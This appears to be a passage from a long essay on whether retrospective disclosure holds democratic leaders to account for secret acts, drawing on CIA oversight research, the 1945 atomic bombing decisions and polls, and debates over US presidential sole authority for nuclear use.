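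A change of leader is one way a secret policy can end, because blame does not fall equally on everyone who holds the office. *Peace at What Price?*, a book on how democracies leave long wars, examines culpability as the reason some leaders are punished politically for a war and others are not. A successor who had no part in a secret policy can stop and disclose it early on at little personal risk, but after continuing it for a year, that successor also has a reason to hide it.

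Scholars dispute whether the fear of losing office makes democratic leaders more careful in general. According to the "selection effects" argument, which *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* reassesses, democratic leaders are more likely than autocrats to lose office if they fail to win a war, so they choose their wars more carefully and tend to pick weak opponents. The political scientist Michael Desch found little evidence that they choose more carefully. Even if the argument is right, it concerns the fear of losing open wars, whose results voters can see. A leader with that fear might avoid a risky secret operation and still order a wrongful one that was sure to succeed.

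### Bentham's tribunal and Sagar's doubts

Bentham held that publicity does only temporary harm, so he thought a democracy could have both secrecy and control by keeping decisions secret at first and reviewing them later. In his *Constitutional Code* he called the public, in its role as judge of officials, the "Public Opinion Tribunal". Sagar calls this delayed review retrospection and sees an advantage in it over scrutiny by a closed committee, because it can take place in the open once the danger has passed. A closed committee may collude with the government or exploit secrets for its own party, and citizens cannot tell whether it does.

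Sagar's first doubt is that officials may destroy the records. In the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, members of the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the proceeds to support rebels in Nicaragua. Some of them then destroyed incriminating documents. Sagar thinks that rules on keeping records could address this. He is more worried that democracies let the executive decide when disclosure has become harmless. A government that has abused its power can then postpone judgement by claiming that the evidence is still dangerous to release. Public pressure may force it to cooperate, but pressure fades, and the government can classify the worst parts of the final report.

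Bentham's remedy was turnover among legislators, because new ones have less reason to protect old secrets. Sagar answers that successors have their own motives. In 2001, shortly before Reagan's papers were due for release, President George W. Bush issued an order that allowed a sitting president to withhold the papers of earlier ones. Archivists and historians expected Reagan's papers to include material on Iran-Contra and on Bush's father, who had been Reagan's vice-president. Successors from the other party may instead release only what embarrasses their rivals. Voters are also unreliable judges, since punishing an incumbent may hand power to a party they like even less. Disclosure and punishment may also come too late to prevent the harm, as Tocqueville feared.

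Retrospective review can fail, as these objections show, but it can deter leaders without succeeding every time. With the numbers used earlier, a sanction two years away outweighs the gain if the chance of exposure is above about 12 per cent. For a sanction twenty years away, the chance must be above about 82 per cent. So Sagar's examples weaken Bentham's case only to a limited extent if reviews are fairly quick, but a great deal if they take a generation.

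Partisan motives can also lead to exposure, because a new government that wants to embarrass the last one has a reason to open its files. An official who foresees a hostile successor should therefore expect a higher *q*. Barack Obama revoked Bush's order on his first full day in office. Sagar grants that retrospection had some success in the Iran-Contra investigation and in Britain's Scott Inquiry, which examined exports of arms-related equipment to Iraq.

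Executives may also cooperate more than famous disputes suggest. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, observes that the executive usually complies voluntarily when Congress requests information. But Selin's example is an investigation of a Facebook group for Border Patrol agents, and an agency has more reason to resist when the request concerns its most sensitive secrets. In the torture inquiry, according to an article published by LSE (2014), the CIA gave the Senate committee access to more than six million pages. It withheld over 9,000 pages that the committee had specifically requested, and it spied on the committee staff's computers.

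The inquiry's outcome was no more encouraging for deterrence. Michael Colaresi, a political scientist who strongly supports later review, wrote in Good Authority (2014) that publishing the summary alone had taken five years and that nobody had been punished. A future torturer in the intelligence services could conclude that his name would be blacked out in any report. In the model's terms, exposure had occurred but *S* was close to zero. President Obama promised never to use such methods again, but Colaresi pointed out that this promise could not bind the next president.

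Colaresi proposes putting more of the power to investigate and publish outside the executive. Norway created an oversight committee after an inquiry found abuses by its intelligence services. Its members are experts with the highest security clearance and can release information to the public. Such a body would answer Sagar's main objection if it were willing to examine decisions about war, but Helga Hernes, who once led the Norwegian committee, reports that such bodies rarely deal with foreign policy and mostly examine the surveillance of a state's own citizens. Many legislatures are weaker still. According to Saideman, Lagassé and Auerswald (2023), in *Legislative Oversight Over the Armed Forces Is Overrated*, many lack security clearances, the power to compel testimony, or enough staff to understand what their armed forces are doing.

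Creating more overseers could also backfire. Tobias Gibson, replying to Colaresi in Good Authority's *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress* (2014), argued that oversight is a burden each institution prefers to leave to another. He accepted that the torture report might make future presidents more careful, at least in the short term, but wanted Congress to examine executive actions when they happen. He quoted James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whose agencies had kept the telephone records programme secret. Clapper admitted, though only after Snowden's leak, that explaining the programme publicly from the start would have avoided the later trouble.

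### Does oversight make democracies weaker or stronger?

Colaresi (2012), in *A Boom with Review*, argued that all these institutions help a country against its enemies, contrary to the common complaint that they help the enemies. Citizens have more reason to support a government while its files are closed if it can point to investigators who will open them later. A government without such investigators has to ask for trust while giving citizens no way to check whether it deserved it.

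To test this, Colaresi assembled a new dataset on three kinds of institution in democracies: freedom of information laws that cover national security, legislative powers of oversight, and press freedom. He then analysed international disputes with a Bradley–Terry model, a method that statisticians also use to rank chess players from the results of their games. In its basic form each competitor has an ability, and the probability that *i* beats *j* is

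a_i / (a_i + a_j)

A state with twice its opponent's ability should therefore win two disputes in three. Colaresi asked whether oversight institutions raise a democracy's ability. He found that democracies with effective oversight were more likely to win disputes than those without it, and could expect to inflict more casualties on the enemy.

His book *Democracy Declassified* (2014) extended the argument with data on major democracies from 1975 to 2005. It found that states with retrospective oversight spent more on their armed forces and had more public support for military action. The United States ranked first among democracies on his measure in 1975, after the reforms that followed Watergate and the exposure of CIA abuses, but by 2005 it had fallen towards the middle of the ranking.

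These results are good evidence against the claim that later scrutiny severely weakens a democracy's foreign policy. They are much weaker evidence that it restrains leaders. A government might win more disputes because it avoids foolish ones, because its people trust it, or because states that manage their archives well also tend to run their militaries well. Higher military spending and more enemy casualties do not suggest restraint either.

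If the promise of later disclosure makes secrecy acceptable, democracies with stronger oversight should be able to act more secretly. *Democracy, transparency, and secrecy in crisis* (2018), a research note by Sam Bell and Carla Martinez Machain, examined this implication with data on private mobilisations, in which a state prepares its forces without announcing it. The test is useful because it separates the ability to keep a secret from success in a crisis, which has many other causes. But a finding in Colaresi's favour would mean only that oversight lets leaders act in secret more freely, not that they use this freedom well. Private mobilisations are also reversible, since troops can go home.

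### Congressional attention and covert regime change

The most direct evidence on restraint comes from American attempts to overthrow foreign governments. Nedal and Schramm (2025), in *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress*, investigated whether presidents started fewer such operations when Congress was paying attention to the CIA. They collected about 1.8 million congressional floor speeches from 1945 to 1991, picked out those that mentioned the CIA or intelligence, and used software that groups texts by vocabulary to find the ones about oversight. They measured attention by the share of all speeches each year that dealt with oversight, and compared it with a list of all known covert American regime-change operations begun between 1947 and 1989.

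With attention at its 90th percentile, the estimated probability that the United States would begin an operation against a given country was less than a third of the probability at the 10th percentile. This estimate controlled for which president was in office, his approval rating, election years, and several features of the target country. The association was also statistically significant when Nedal and Schramm treated each year as a single observation, to avoid inflating the sample by counting every possible target separately. Opposition control of Congress made no clear difference.

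Formal rules do not explain the pattern well. Operations fell sharply before Congress reformed intelligence oversight in the mid-1970s, and they rose again in the 1980s, when many of the new rules were still in force.

Nedal and Schramm avoid strong causal claims from these figures alone and turn to declassified documents to see what officials were thinking. In the 1950s Senator Mike Mansfield campaigned for a joint congressional committee on intelligence. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, warned the National Security Council in 1956 that such a committee would bring closer scrutiny from many more legislators and quickly draw in the State Department and perhaps the White House. He probably would not have written this unless he expected the committee to make a difference. The Senate rejected Mansfield's proposal by 59 votes to 27, although his party had a majority. In those years leading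 members of both parties preferred not to know about the CIA's activities. As late as 1966 the Republican leader in the Senate, Everett Dirksen, said of the agency's mistakes, "You can't discuss them."

By 1975, congressional attention to the CIA was close to its peak. President Gerald Ford and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger wanted to keep the MPLA, a left-wing movement, from taking power in Angola as Portugal withdrew. Nedal and Schramm find that the attention from Congress constrained the White House before anyone had introduced a bill about Angola, and that it affected the length, scale and methods of the operation, but did not prevent it. Reagan later intervened in Central America despite congressional resistance, and some of his officials' actions directly broke rules Congress had made. Hearings and indictments followed, and Congress passed a stricter law on covert action in 1991.

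One weakness of the statistical evidence is that the list contains only *known* operations. If presidents respond to attention by hiding their operations better, the list will omit some operations from years when attention was high, and the evidence will overstate the restraint. Decades of declassification have probably reduced this problem but cannot have eliminated it. Nedal and Schramm note that Colaresi suspects even strong oversight may not deter abuse, because executives learn from earlier cases how to avoid exposure.

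The evidence also concerns early exposure. A floor speech can reveal an operation within days, while officials are still planning it or carrying it out. In the simple model, *T* is then very small, and the disclosure may ruin the operation as well as get its author punished. So the fact that congressional speeches restrained the CIA in 1975 is weak evidence that the prospect of a historian's book in 2005 would have done the same.

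### One-shot and entrenching acts

Covert regime change is the closest thing to a one-shot act in this research. A coup like the one in Iran can be over in days. But the same list includes long campaigns of propaganda and subversion, which Congress could have stopped partway through, and Nedal and Schramm's main estimate combines both kinds. Attention may have mostly prevented the slow ones. Even a quick coup usually needs months of preparation, money and local partners, all of which create chances for leaks. An act that a leader could order and complete within an hour would create far fewer chances.

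The stakes also differ. Overthrowing the government of a small country brings a limited gain, which a moderate risk of scandal may outweigh. In the illustrative model, *q* × *S* is at most 50, so a leader who expected to gain more than 50 would go ahead however quickly the sanction came. A leader who believed that using a decisive weapon would end a war could easily value its use that highly. No statistical study can show how fear of exposure affects nuclear first use, because the only country to have used nuclear weapons did so in a single week of 1945, and records of nuclear decisions often stay secret for decades.

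For entrenching acts the evidence is weaker still, because it excludes the leaders who succeeded. *Democracy Declassified* cites Nixon's resignation and Iran-Contra's damage to Reagan's popularity as signs that presidents are punished for abusing secrecy, but both men failed to shield themselves. A leader who had succeeded might still control the archives, and nobody could count the case as an abuse. Studies of established democracies also tend to leave out countries where a leader abolished effective oversight, because those countries may no longer qualify as democracies. So even if known abusers are usually punished, a leader who expects to become untouchable may not be deterred at all.

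Colaresi argues, in a passage that Gibson quoted in Good Authority, that even a powerful executive depends on others: "The captain still needs a crew", and someone to pay for the ship. A leader who plans to abolish elections needs soldiers, officials and legislators to go along, and they can refuse before the act is complete. Their refusal depends on the leader needing many people, and on enough of them understanding what they are helping to do. It does not depend on a later inquiry, although the fear of one may encourage it.

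## What did later scrutiny change about the atomic bombings of 1945?

The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, employed more than 120,000 people, and very few of them knew what they were making. They do not fit Colaresi's remark that a captain needs a crew, which assumes that the crew know roughly where the ship is going. The United States dropped one bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, a collection of declassified records (Burr, 2005), puts the immediate deaths at no fewer than 70,000 in Hiroshima and 39,000 in Nagasaki, and cites the historian Richard Frank's estimate of between 100,000 and 200,000 deaths in all.

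Nearly everyone with a right to object learned of the atomic bomb only after its first use. Historians have since had eighty years to examine the decision, with most of the American records open. If later scrutiny can achieve much after an irreversible act, the results should be visible in this case.

### Who knew before August 1945

Most members of Congress did not know they were funding the bomb. In 1944 they authorised $800 million through an innocuous clause whose purpose only eight legislators understood, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* recounts that congressional leaders told other members such items were part of the war effort and not to be questioned. Senator Harry Truman, who headed a committee on waste in the war effort, questioned the spending until Henry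 Stimson, the secretary of war, persuaded him to stop.

Stimson's deputy, Robert Patterson (1945), warned him that February in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* that members of Congress were growing impatient. Two weeks earlier, Patterson had told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had already spent $1.2 billion, then declined to answer several questions. The subcommittee did not object. But Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on another subcommittee, threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson told Engel that he himself did not know the nature of the project. He then advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he expected would satisfy Engel for the time being. Engel came close to being Hamilton's discerning legislator, but the rumours he had heard were about waste.

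Truman became president when Franklin Roosevelt died on 12 April, and had his first full briefing on the bomb on 25 April. Stimson and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, gave him two papers, one 23 pages long, in a meeting of at most 45 minutes. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, doubts that anyone could have absorbed so much new material in that time. Groves had already written in his paper that Japan was the target and always had been.

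Historians disagree about how much Truman decided. Burr reports that Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think he made a real choice. Barton Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb, and Robert Norris describes Truman's decision as one not to override existing plans. This matters for accountability because voters can hardly judge a decision without knowing who made it.

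Stimson also chaired the Interim Committee, a small group of officials and scientists that advised on the bomb and included no sitting legislators. On 31 May its members agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant that employed many workers and was closely surrounded by their houses, and they soon recommended an attack without warning. In June they also proposed revoking the clause of the wartime Quebec agreement that barred the United States and Britain from using the bomb against a third party without each other's consent. In July Britain consented to the bomb's use. The rules in 1945 therefore did require prior authorisation, but from an allied government rather than from Congress.

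Soviet spies also got past the project's secrecy, despite the more than 1,500 leak investigations reported in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). By July 1945, Stalin knew more about the bomb than almost any member of Congress did.

### Where dissent stopped

A few insiders objected, and officials considered some of their objections. In June 1945 the Franck Report, written by a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory under the Nobel laureate James Franck, argued against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island instead. It warned that a nuclear arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and that international control would be difficult to achieve if the United States had already used the bomb in war. The laboratory's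 director, Arthur Compton, sent the report to Stimson with his own reservations. Days later Compton, Robert Oppenheimer and two other leading physicists recommended early military use, and on 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed its earlier advice.

Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, wanted to give Japan a preliminary warning. General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, worried in May about the "opprobrium" that an ill-considered use might bring. According to History News Network's *New Information Spotlights General Dwight D. Eisenhower's Early Misgivings* (2015), Marshall is the only high-level official whose doubts about using the bomb against cities are on record from before Hiroshima. Bernstein thinks Truman and his advisers saw no reason to explore alternatives, because they assumed the bomb was a legitimate weapon.

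In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, the physicist Leo Szilard (1945) wrote of discoveries "of which the people of the United States are not aware". He asked Truman to rule out atomic attacks unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. He and 69 colleagues signed the version of 17 July. According to the Nuclear Museum, it passed from Szilard to Compton, Kenneth Nichols and then Groves, who did not send it on until August. An assistant to Stimson filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

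Meanwhile, Groves was looking for a way to act against Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* describes his letter to Churchill's science adviser about a meeting Szilard had requested in 1943. Groves hoped to learn that Szilard had mentioned secret information. Two later lists in the project's files sorted the signers of Szilard's petition into "Important" and "Not Important" and often recorded when each had left the project. The editor of the petition's online text infers that officials used these lists for retaliation.

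Scientists at the laboratory were more divided than the petition suggests. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) reproduces figures from a poll of 150 of them that July, in which 15 per cent favoured using the bombs in whatever way was militarily most effective, and 46 per cent favoured a "military demonstration in Japan" with a new chance to surrender before full use. The 46 per cent figure is hard to interpret, since a military demonstration might itself have meant attacking a target.

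The petition might not have changed Truman's mind. On 26 July the United States, Britain and China published the Potsdam Declaration, which set out terms and threatened Japan with "prompt and utter destruction". The Japanese prime minister said his government could only ignore it. On a generous interpretation, that met Szilard's condition. But the declaration did not mention the bomb, and it left out the promise Stimson had wanted to include, that Japan could keep its emperor.

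Truman may also have misunderstood what he was approving. On 25 July he wrote in his diary that the target would be "a purely military one" and that the bomb would hit soldiers and sailors, not women and children. Wellerstein argues that he sincerely believed this, perhaps because Stimson had just persuaded him to spare Kyoto. Bernstein and Frank, among others, allow that he may have been deceiving himself. Wellerstein also doubts whether Truman understood that two bombs would fall in quick succession. A telegram to him had projected one bomb of the tested type around 6 August and another around the 24th, but had not mentioned the untested uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. If Wellerstein is right, the secrecy left even the president poorly informed.

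### What the public learned, and when

Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima sixteen hours after the explosion. Officials had prepared the statement in advance, and Prologue Magazine reproduces the note in which Truman approved its release but asked them to wait until at least 2 August. The statement described Hiroshima as an important Japanese army base. It disclosed the bombing in less than a day, but the project only about three years after it began.

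The second bomb fell about two and a half days after the announcement of the first, which in principle left time for somebody to object, but Congress was in recess. The *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945* (1945) required commanders to drop additional bombs as soon as the project's staff had them ready, and it reserved all discussion of the weapon to Stimson and Truman.

The arguments behind the decision came out much more slowly. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed the Franck Report in May 1946, and that August the *New Yorker* published John Hersey's *Hiroshima*, which described what the bomb had done to six survivors. The criticism troubled Stimson, who replied with an influential defence in *Harper's*. *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, which Szilard circulated with an early draft of his petition, bears a declassification date of November 1961. Truman's Potsdam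 diary surfaced only after his death in 1972. The government did not release the complete wartime series of intercepted Japanese diplomatic messages until the early 1990s.

Even with these records, historians still disagree about the bombings. In July 1946 the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study, concluded that Japan would probably have surrendered before November 1945 even without the atomic bombs, a Soviet attack or an invasion. Bernstein and others have since criticised its evidence. Alperovitz argues that American leaders knew that a Soviet declaration of war and a promise that Japan could keep its emperor would probably have been enough to bring about surrender. Herbert Bix doubts that the promise would have worked. Historians also disagree about how much postwar defenders of the bombings exaggerated planners' casualty estimates for an invasion.

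### Eighty years of polls

Gallup (2005) dates its first survey on the bombings to 10–15 August 1945. When asked "Do you approve or disapprove of using the new atomic bomb on Japanese cities?", 85 per cent of respondents approved. Gallup has elsewhere placed the survey about two weeks after the attacks, shortly after the emperor announced the surrender. On either date, respondents knew that the bombs had fallen and that the war was ending or over.

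*Fortune* magazine offered more choices that autumn, in a poll that Jackson (1945), in *The Quarter's Polls*, reprinted with its full wording:

- 53.5 per cent said that the United States should have used the two bombs on cities, as it did;
- 22.7 per cent said that it should have quickly used many more before Japan had a chance to surrender;
- 13.8 per cent said that it should first have dropped one on an unpopulated region, and a second on a city only if Japan still refused to surrender;
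- 4.5 per cent said that it should not have used any.

The last two groups make up 18.3 per cent.

Later pollsters asked different questions. From 1990 to 2005, Gallup asked people whether, looking back, they approved of the bombing. In 2009, Quinnipiac University asked more than 2,400 voters whether it had been the right thing to do, according to HeraldNet's *Most Americans support WWII atomic bombings, poll says*. The Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025) reports how many Americans considered it justified. The last column below is a calculation that excludes respondents with no opinion.

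| Poll | In favour (%) | Against (%) | In favour, among those with an opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, August 1945 | 85 | 10 | 89 |
| *Fortune*, November 1945 | 76.2 | 18.3 | 81 |
| Gallup, 1990 | 53 | 41 | 56 |
| Gallup, 2005 | 57 | 38 | 60 |
| Quinnipiac, 2009 | 61 | 22 | 73 |
| Pew, 2015 | 56 | 34 | 62 |
| Pew, June 2025 | 35 | 31 | 53 |

Support was clearly much lower by 1990 than in 1945, but the trend since then is less certain. In 2015, when Pew found 56 per cent support, another poll found that only 46 per cent called the bombing "the right thing to do", according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017). The steep fall to 35 per cent in 2025 is partly due to changes in Pew's method. Pew had added an explicit "not sure" option, which a third of respondents chose, and had moved from telephone interviews to a mostly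 online panel. Among people with an opinion, support fell from 62 to 53 per cent.

### What changed and what remained

The first correction came within days. On 10 August, Groves told Marshall in a memorandum that a third bomb would be ready after the 17th or 18th. Marshall wrote on it that releasing the bomb over Japan required "express authority from the President". That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing. According to the diary of Henry Wallace, his secretary of commerce, Truman said that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible and that he did not like killing "all those kids".

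Public scrutiny had little to do with the change in procedure. Truman made it after Stimson briefed him on the scale of the destruction on 8 August, before any journalist or legislator had investigated. Bernstein and Sherwin argue that tighter control from Washington could have prevented the attack on Nagasaki. Robert Maddox replies that a second bomb was necessary to stop Japanese hardliners from explaining away the first.

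A British telegram in the National Security Archive, *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017), shows that Truman was still considering a third atomic attack that day, hours before the Japanese surrender reached him. His order transferred control of the bomb from commanders to himself, but gave no one outside the executive a say.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a better example of what late disclosure can achieve. In the autumn of 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have given the armed forces a large part in controlling atomic energy. Szilard and other scientists, whose objections had had no effect in July, could now lobby legislators and speak to the press. The bill failed, and Congress instead put production of the weapons under a civilian commission. It also created a joint committee of both chambers and required the commission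 to keep it "fully and currently informed". Legislators on that committee were therefore entitled to more than the list of roads and houses that Engel had been given.

But the act left the president free to order the use of the bomb without asking Congress. It also extended the secrecy by making information about atomic weapons secret by default, and the worst disclosures could carry the death penalty. Secrecy had public support. In October 1945, 71 per cent of Americans wanted the United States to keep the secret of making atomic bombs to itself, and 17 per cent wanted the United Nations Security Council to control it, according to polls compiled by Jackson. The Federation of American Scientists traces several Cold War secrecy practices to the Manhattan Project, including hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress.

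In one respect, later scrutiny weakened prior control over the bomb. Leading senators were indignant when they learned in 1947 that Britain had held a veto over its use by the United States. Their objection was reasonable, since a foreign government had held a power that Congress lacked. A new agreement in January 1948 dropped the requirement for British consent, but no domestic veto replaced it.

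A norm against using nuclear weapons also developed after 1945, and no state has used one in war since. In August 1950, with American troops retreating in Korea, Gallup found that 60 per cent of Americans opposed using the bomb there. Knowledge of what had happened at Hiroshima probably contributed, and perhaps fear of retaliation did too, because the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb in 1949. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald describes a general loss of legitimacy for nuclear weapons. CISAC's *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, an article from a Stanford research centre, uses a survey about the 1945 attacks to dispute that the American public ever adopted an ethical taboo. Stanford News reports that a survey experiment about a hypothetical war with Iran also found little support for the idea of a taboo.

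Later scrutiny could not help the dead, or the survivors who later fell ill from radiation, and it did not prevent the arms race that Franck's committee had predicted. American restraint might not have prevented the arms race either, as was also true later with the hydrogen bomb. But the committee had wanted the bomb's first demonstration to be carefully managed, and by the time the public could read its warning, the bomb had already been used on a city.

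### Approval and consent

On one reading of this history, late accountability worked, because the public learned what its government had done and found no fault with it. The *Fortune* poll supports this reading better than Gallup's because it offered alternatives, and only 13.8 per cent chose the one that resembled the Franck Report's proposal. Respondents who wanted more bombs outnumbered all the critics combined. Most Americans still approved in 2005, when anyone could read Hersey, Szilard and the intercepted messages. In the survey that CISAC describes, which asked about other ways of ending the war, most respondents remained supportive but wished that the government had explored the alternatives.

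Critics of this reading can answer that people did not consent to the bombings by approving of them once victory was won, because they had never been shown the alternatives while those were still available. Respondents in 1945 knew that the bombs had worked and that the war was over or nearly so, but they had read none of the secret arguments about warnings or the emperor. In the same *Fortune* survey, about 53 per cent thought that Japan would have held out for six months or longer without the bomb, though they had no access to the intelligence needed to check that estimate. Elections were not much help either. When Gallup asked in October 1945 what the country's most important problem would be in the next year, 2 per cent named control of the atomic bomb and 42 per cent named jobs.

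The critics are right that later approval is not consent, because people can consent only while they can still refuse. A favourable poll afterwards can show that voters do not wish to punish a president, but not that they authorised him. Such a poll also records the judgement of Americans alone, and most of the people who died were Japanese civilians.

Even so, the polls make it hard to believe that Americans would have refused if Truman had asked them. Public opinion may even have pushed officials towards harsher choices. In June 1945 John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, thought a promise to keep the emperor might cause "repercussions at home", though he understood that Japan was very unlikely to surrender without one. Congress could have debated that promise openly in July without learning about the bomb. It might well have rejected the promise, and the war might have ended the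 same way, but elected representatives would have taken responsibility for the terms while they could still change them.

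## Could anyone be held to account after a nuclear first use today?

When Truman stopped the atomic bombing in August 1945, he took the decision to use the bomb away from his commanders and reserved it for himself. His successors have largely kept that power. First use means using a nuclear weapon when nobody has used one against you or your allies. China and India have pledged not to do this, but the United States has declined to. Its president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent, and this power, called sole authority, covers first use as well as retaliation.

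Whether anyone could hold a president to account for using nuclear weapons first depends mostly on the target. If the target were another nuclear power, there might be no courts or voters left to do it. If it were a country without nuclear weapons, American institutions would survive, but it is less clear whether the people in them would want to punish anyone.

### How a launch order passes

Wherever the president travels, a military officer follows with a 40-pound briefcase, usually called the "football", which contains what the president needs to order a nuclear strike, as Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* describes. In outline, an order passes through four steps:

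1. The president picks a strike option, normally after a call with the defence secretary and senior officers. They can advise against it but have no veto.
2. The president reads out a code from a personal card, which proves to the officers at the other end that the order is genuine.
3. A command centre sends a short coded message to the crews of the chosen missiles, submarines or bombers.
4. The crews compare it with codes they already hold and carry out the order. Land-based missiles can leave within minutes, and nobody can recall them.

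Two people must act together at several points in this chain, but they check only that the order is authentic. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course, and his career ended soon afterwards.

Officers have a duty to refuse illegal orders. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded American nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that if he had doubted an order's legality, he would have said he was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen then, Kehler said he did not know exactly. Officers might refuse, but this is not a reliable safeguard, especially since they would have minutes to decide and the president could replace them.

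Presidents have understood how much power this gives them. Nixon told reporters during the 1974 impeachment proceedings that he could pick up a telephone and "in 25 minutes 70 million people will be dead", according to Harvard Magazine.

### Three ways for citizens to have a say

In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), Sterre van Buuren considers whether citizens could control nuclear use by any democratic route. She defines democracy by its procedures, so citizens must control decisions, but those decisions need not be just, peaceful or kind to foreigners. She also grants that nuclear weapons deter attacks and are worth their risks, because a democracy that keeps an arsenal must already believe this. Her argument therefore does not depend on the weapons being immoral or useless.

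She distinguishes three "modes" of control:

- In the **representative** mode, citizens choose between candidates who differ, and can later remove the winner.
- In the **pluralist** mode, organisations such as parties, unions and campaign groups press the government on behalf of their members, and rival branches of government can check it.
- In the **participatory** mode, citizens take part directly, for example through a referendum or a citizens' assembly. They can also refuse to cooperate.

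A policy is democratic if citizens have real power over it, either before or after the decision. That power requires political freedom, equality among citizens and enough information to judge what the government is doing. Van Buuren concludes that nuclear use fails this test both before and after the decision, though for different reasons.

### Why voters cannot consent beforehand

American legislators vote on the defence budget every year, and voters can replace them if they disagree with those votes. But paying for an arsenal does not mean agreeing to any particular use of it. One person decides whether to use the weapons, so campaign groups, courts and ordinary citizens have no part in the decision. The same is broadly true elsewhere. Van Buuren notes that France requires two military officials to verify a launch order and Israel requires two people to authorise one, but neither arrangement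 includes another branch of government.

In the remaining mode, the representative one, citizens may have consented to nuclear use by electing the president. Van Buuren objects that deterrence gives candidates a strong reason to mislead voters. Two candidates might both support keeping the arsenal, though only one would use it in a losing war. The other would never use it but wants enemies to believe otherwise. If the second candidate admits this, the threat loses its force, so both have to say the same thing in public. Citizens who want the threat without the strike cannot tell which candidate to vote for, and they cannot debate the matter openly without weakening the policy they prefer.

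It is fair to reply that voters never know how a candidate will behave in an emergency, and choose partly on character and judgement. This suggests that a president has a mandate, though a vague one. But candidates can usually be candid about a policy without undermining it. A candidate who opposes a tax rise, for example, can say so without making the tax system collapse.

Van Buuren thinks governments could avoid the problem by relying on "existential deterrence", the idea that an arsenal frightens enemies simply by existing. A government could then openly promise its citizens never to fire. She admits that this requires something close to doublethink, since citizens would have to trust the promise while hoping the enemy did not.

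### Minutes for retaliation, days for first use

The usual defence of sole authority is that enemy missiles could arrive within minutes of detection, before a legislature could meet. Van Buuren partly accepts this, but she questions how often a country needs to retaliate within minutes.

A small country might have nothing left to save after a nuclear attack. A 1954 estimate held that ten 10-megaton weapons could effectively destroy the United Kingdom, and a similar estimate for France was about fifteen. For such countries, the threat of retaliation serves mainly to deter the first attack, and surviving submarines could retaliate days or weeks later. India has chosen delayed retaliation, which would give it time to reassemble a government. Larger countries have a better case for speed, because an early counterstrike might destroy weapons that the enemy has not yet fired.

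An attack could also kill everyone with the authority to respond. Governments can guard against this by delegating authority in advance, as Eisenhower did to certain commanders, but then unelected officers might make the decision. Van Buuren sees a paradox in reserving the decision for elected leaders, because they would have to order a strike before they are killed, which leaves no time to consult anyone else.

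None of this applies to first use in the same way, because no missile is on its way. Van Buuren cites a 1985 American estimate that the government would have two or three days to decide on a nuclear first strike if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. The estimate is old and concerns one scenario. She accepts that a country might have less time if it faced sudden defeat or planned to strike before an enemy could, but thinks it would still have far more than a few minutes.

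Two or three days would be enough to consult a small group of legislators or judges, as she suggests, but American procedures do not use that time. Congress's ordinary process would take too long. A committee had ten days to consider Kaine's resolution on Iran in 2025, and a first use could be over well before such a deadline.

Defenders of sole authority have arguments besides speed. Two of these defenders, Rachel Whitlark and Brendan Green, take part in *Policy Roundtable*, a 2019 debate among Jackson, Tannenwald and colleagues. Planners want nuclear weapons always to work when a legitimate order comes and never to go off otherwise. Whitlark and Green believe requiring several people's consent would move American policy too far towards "never". The requirement could also compromise secrecy and make allies doubt American protection, which might lead some of them to build their own bombs.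 Green adds that formal checks may not work anyway, since Eisenhower found ways around constraints Congress had imposed on nuclear matters.

The argument from secrecy is the hardest to answer. A strike meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons on the ground depends on surprise, and a leak could prompt the enemy to fire them first. Van Buuren acknowledges this risk, so she would consult only a few discreet people. Her case for wider consultation is stronger when the target has no nuclear weapons, because a leak would ruin the surprise but would not bring nuclear retaliation. In Green's example, a determined president evaded a rule, which is at least as much a reason to write a better rule as to have none.

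### Why accountability afterwards fails

Even if citizens cannot consent to a nuclear strike beforehand, they might still judge it afterwards. The first obstacle van Buuren considers is secrecy. She cites the historian Matthew Connelly's figure that American nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to be declassified. With that delay, documents about a strike ordered in 2026 would be released in 2083. She also reports that the American government hid nuclear accidents and greatly understated the cost of its arsenal.

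The public would learn of a nuclear strike within hours, so a disclosure lag of 57 years could apply only to the reasoning behind it. The intelligence, the advice the president rejected and the other options considered might stay secret. Voters would know what had happened but would struggle to judge whether it had been necessary, much as Americans did in 1945.

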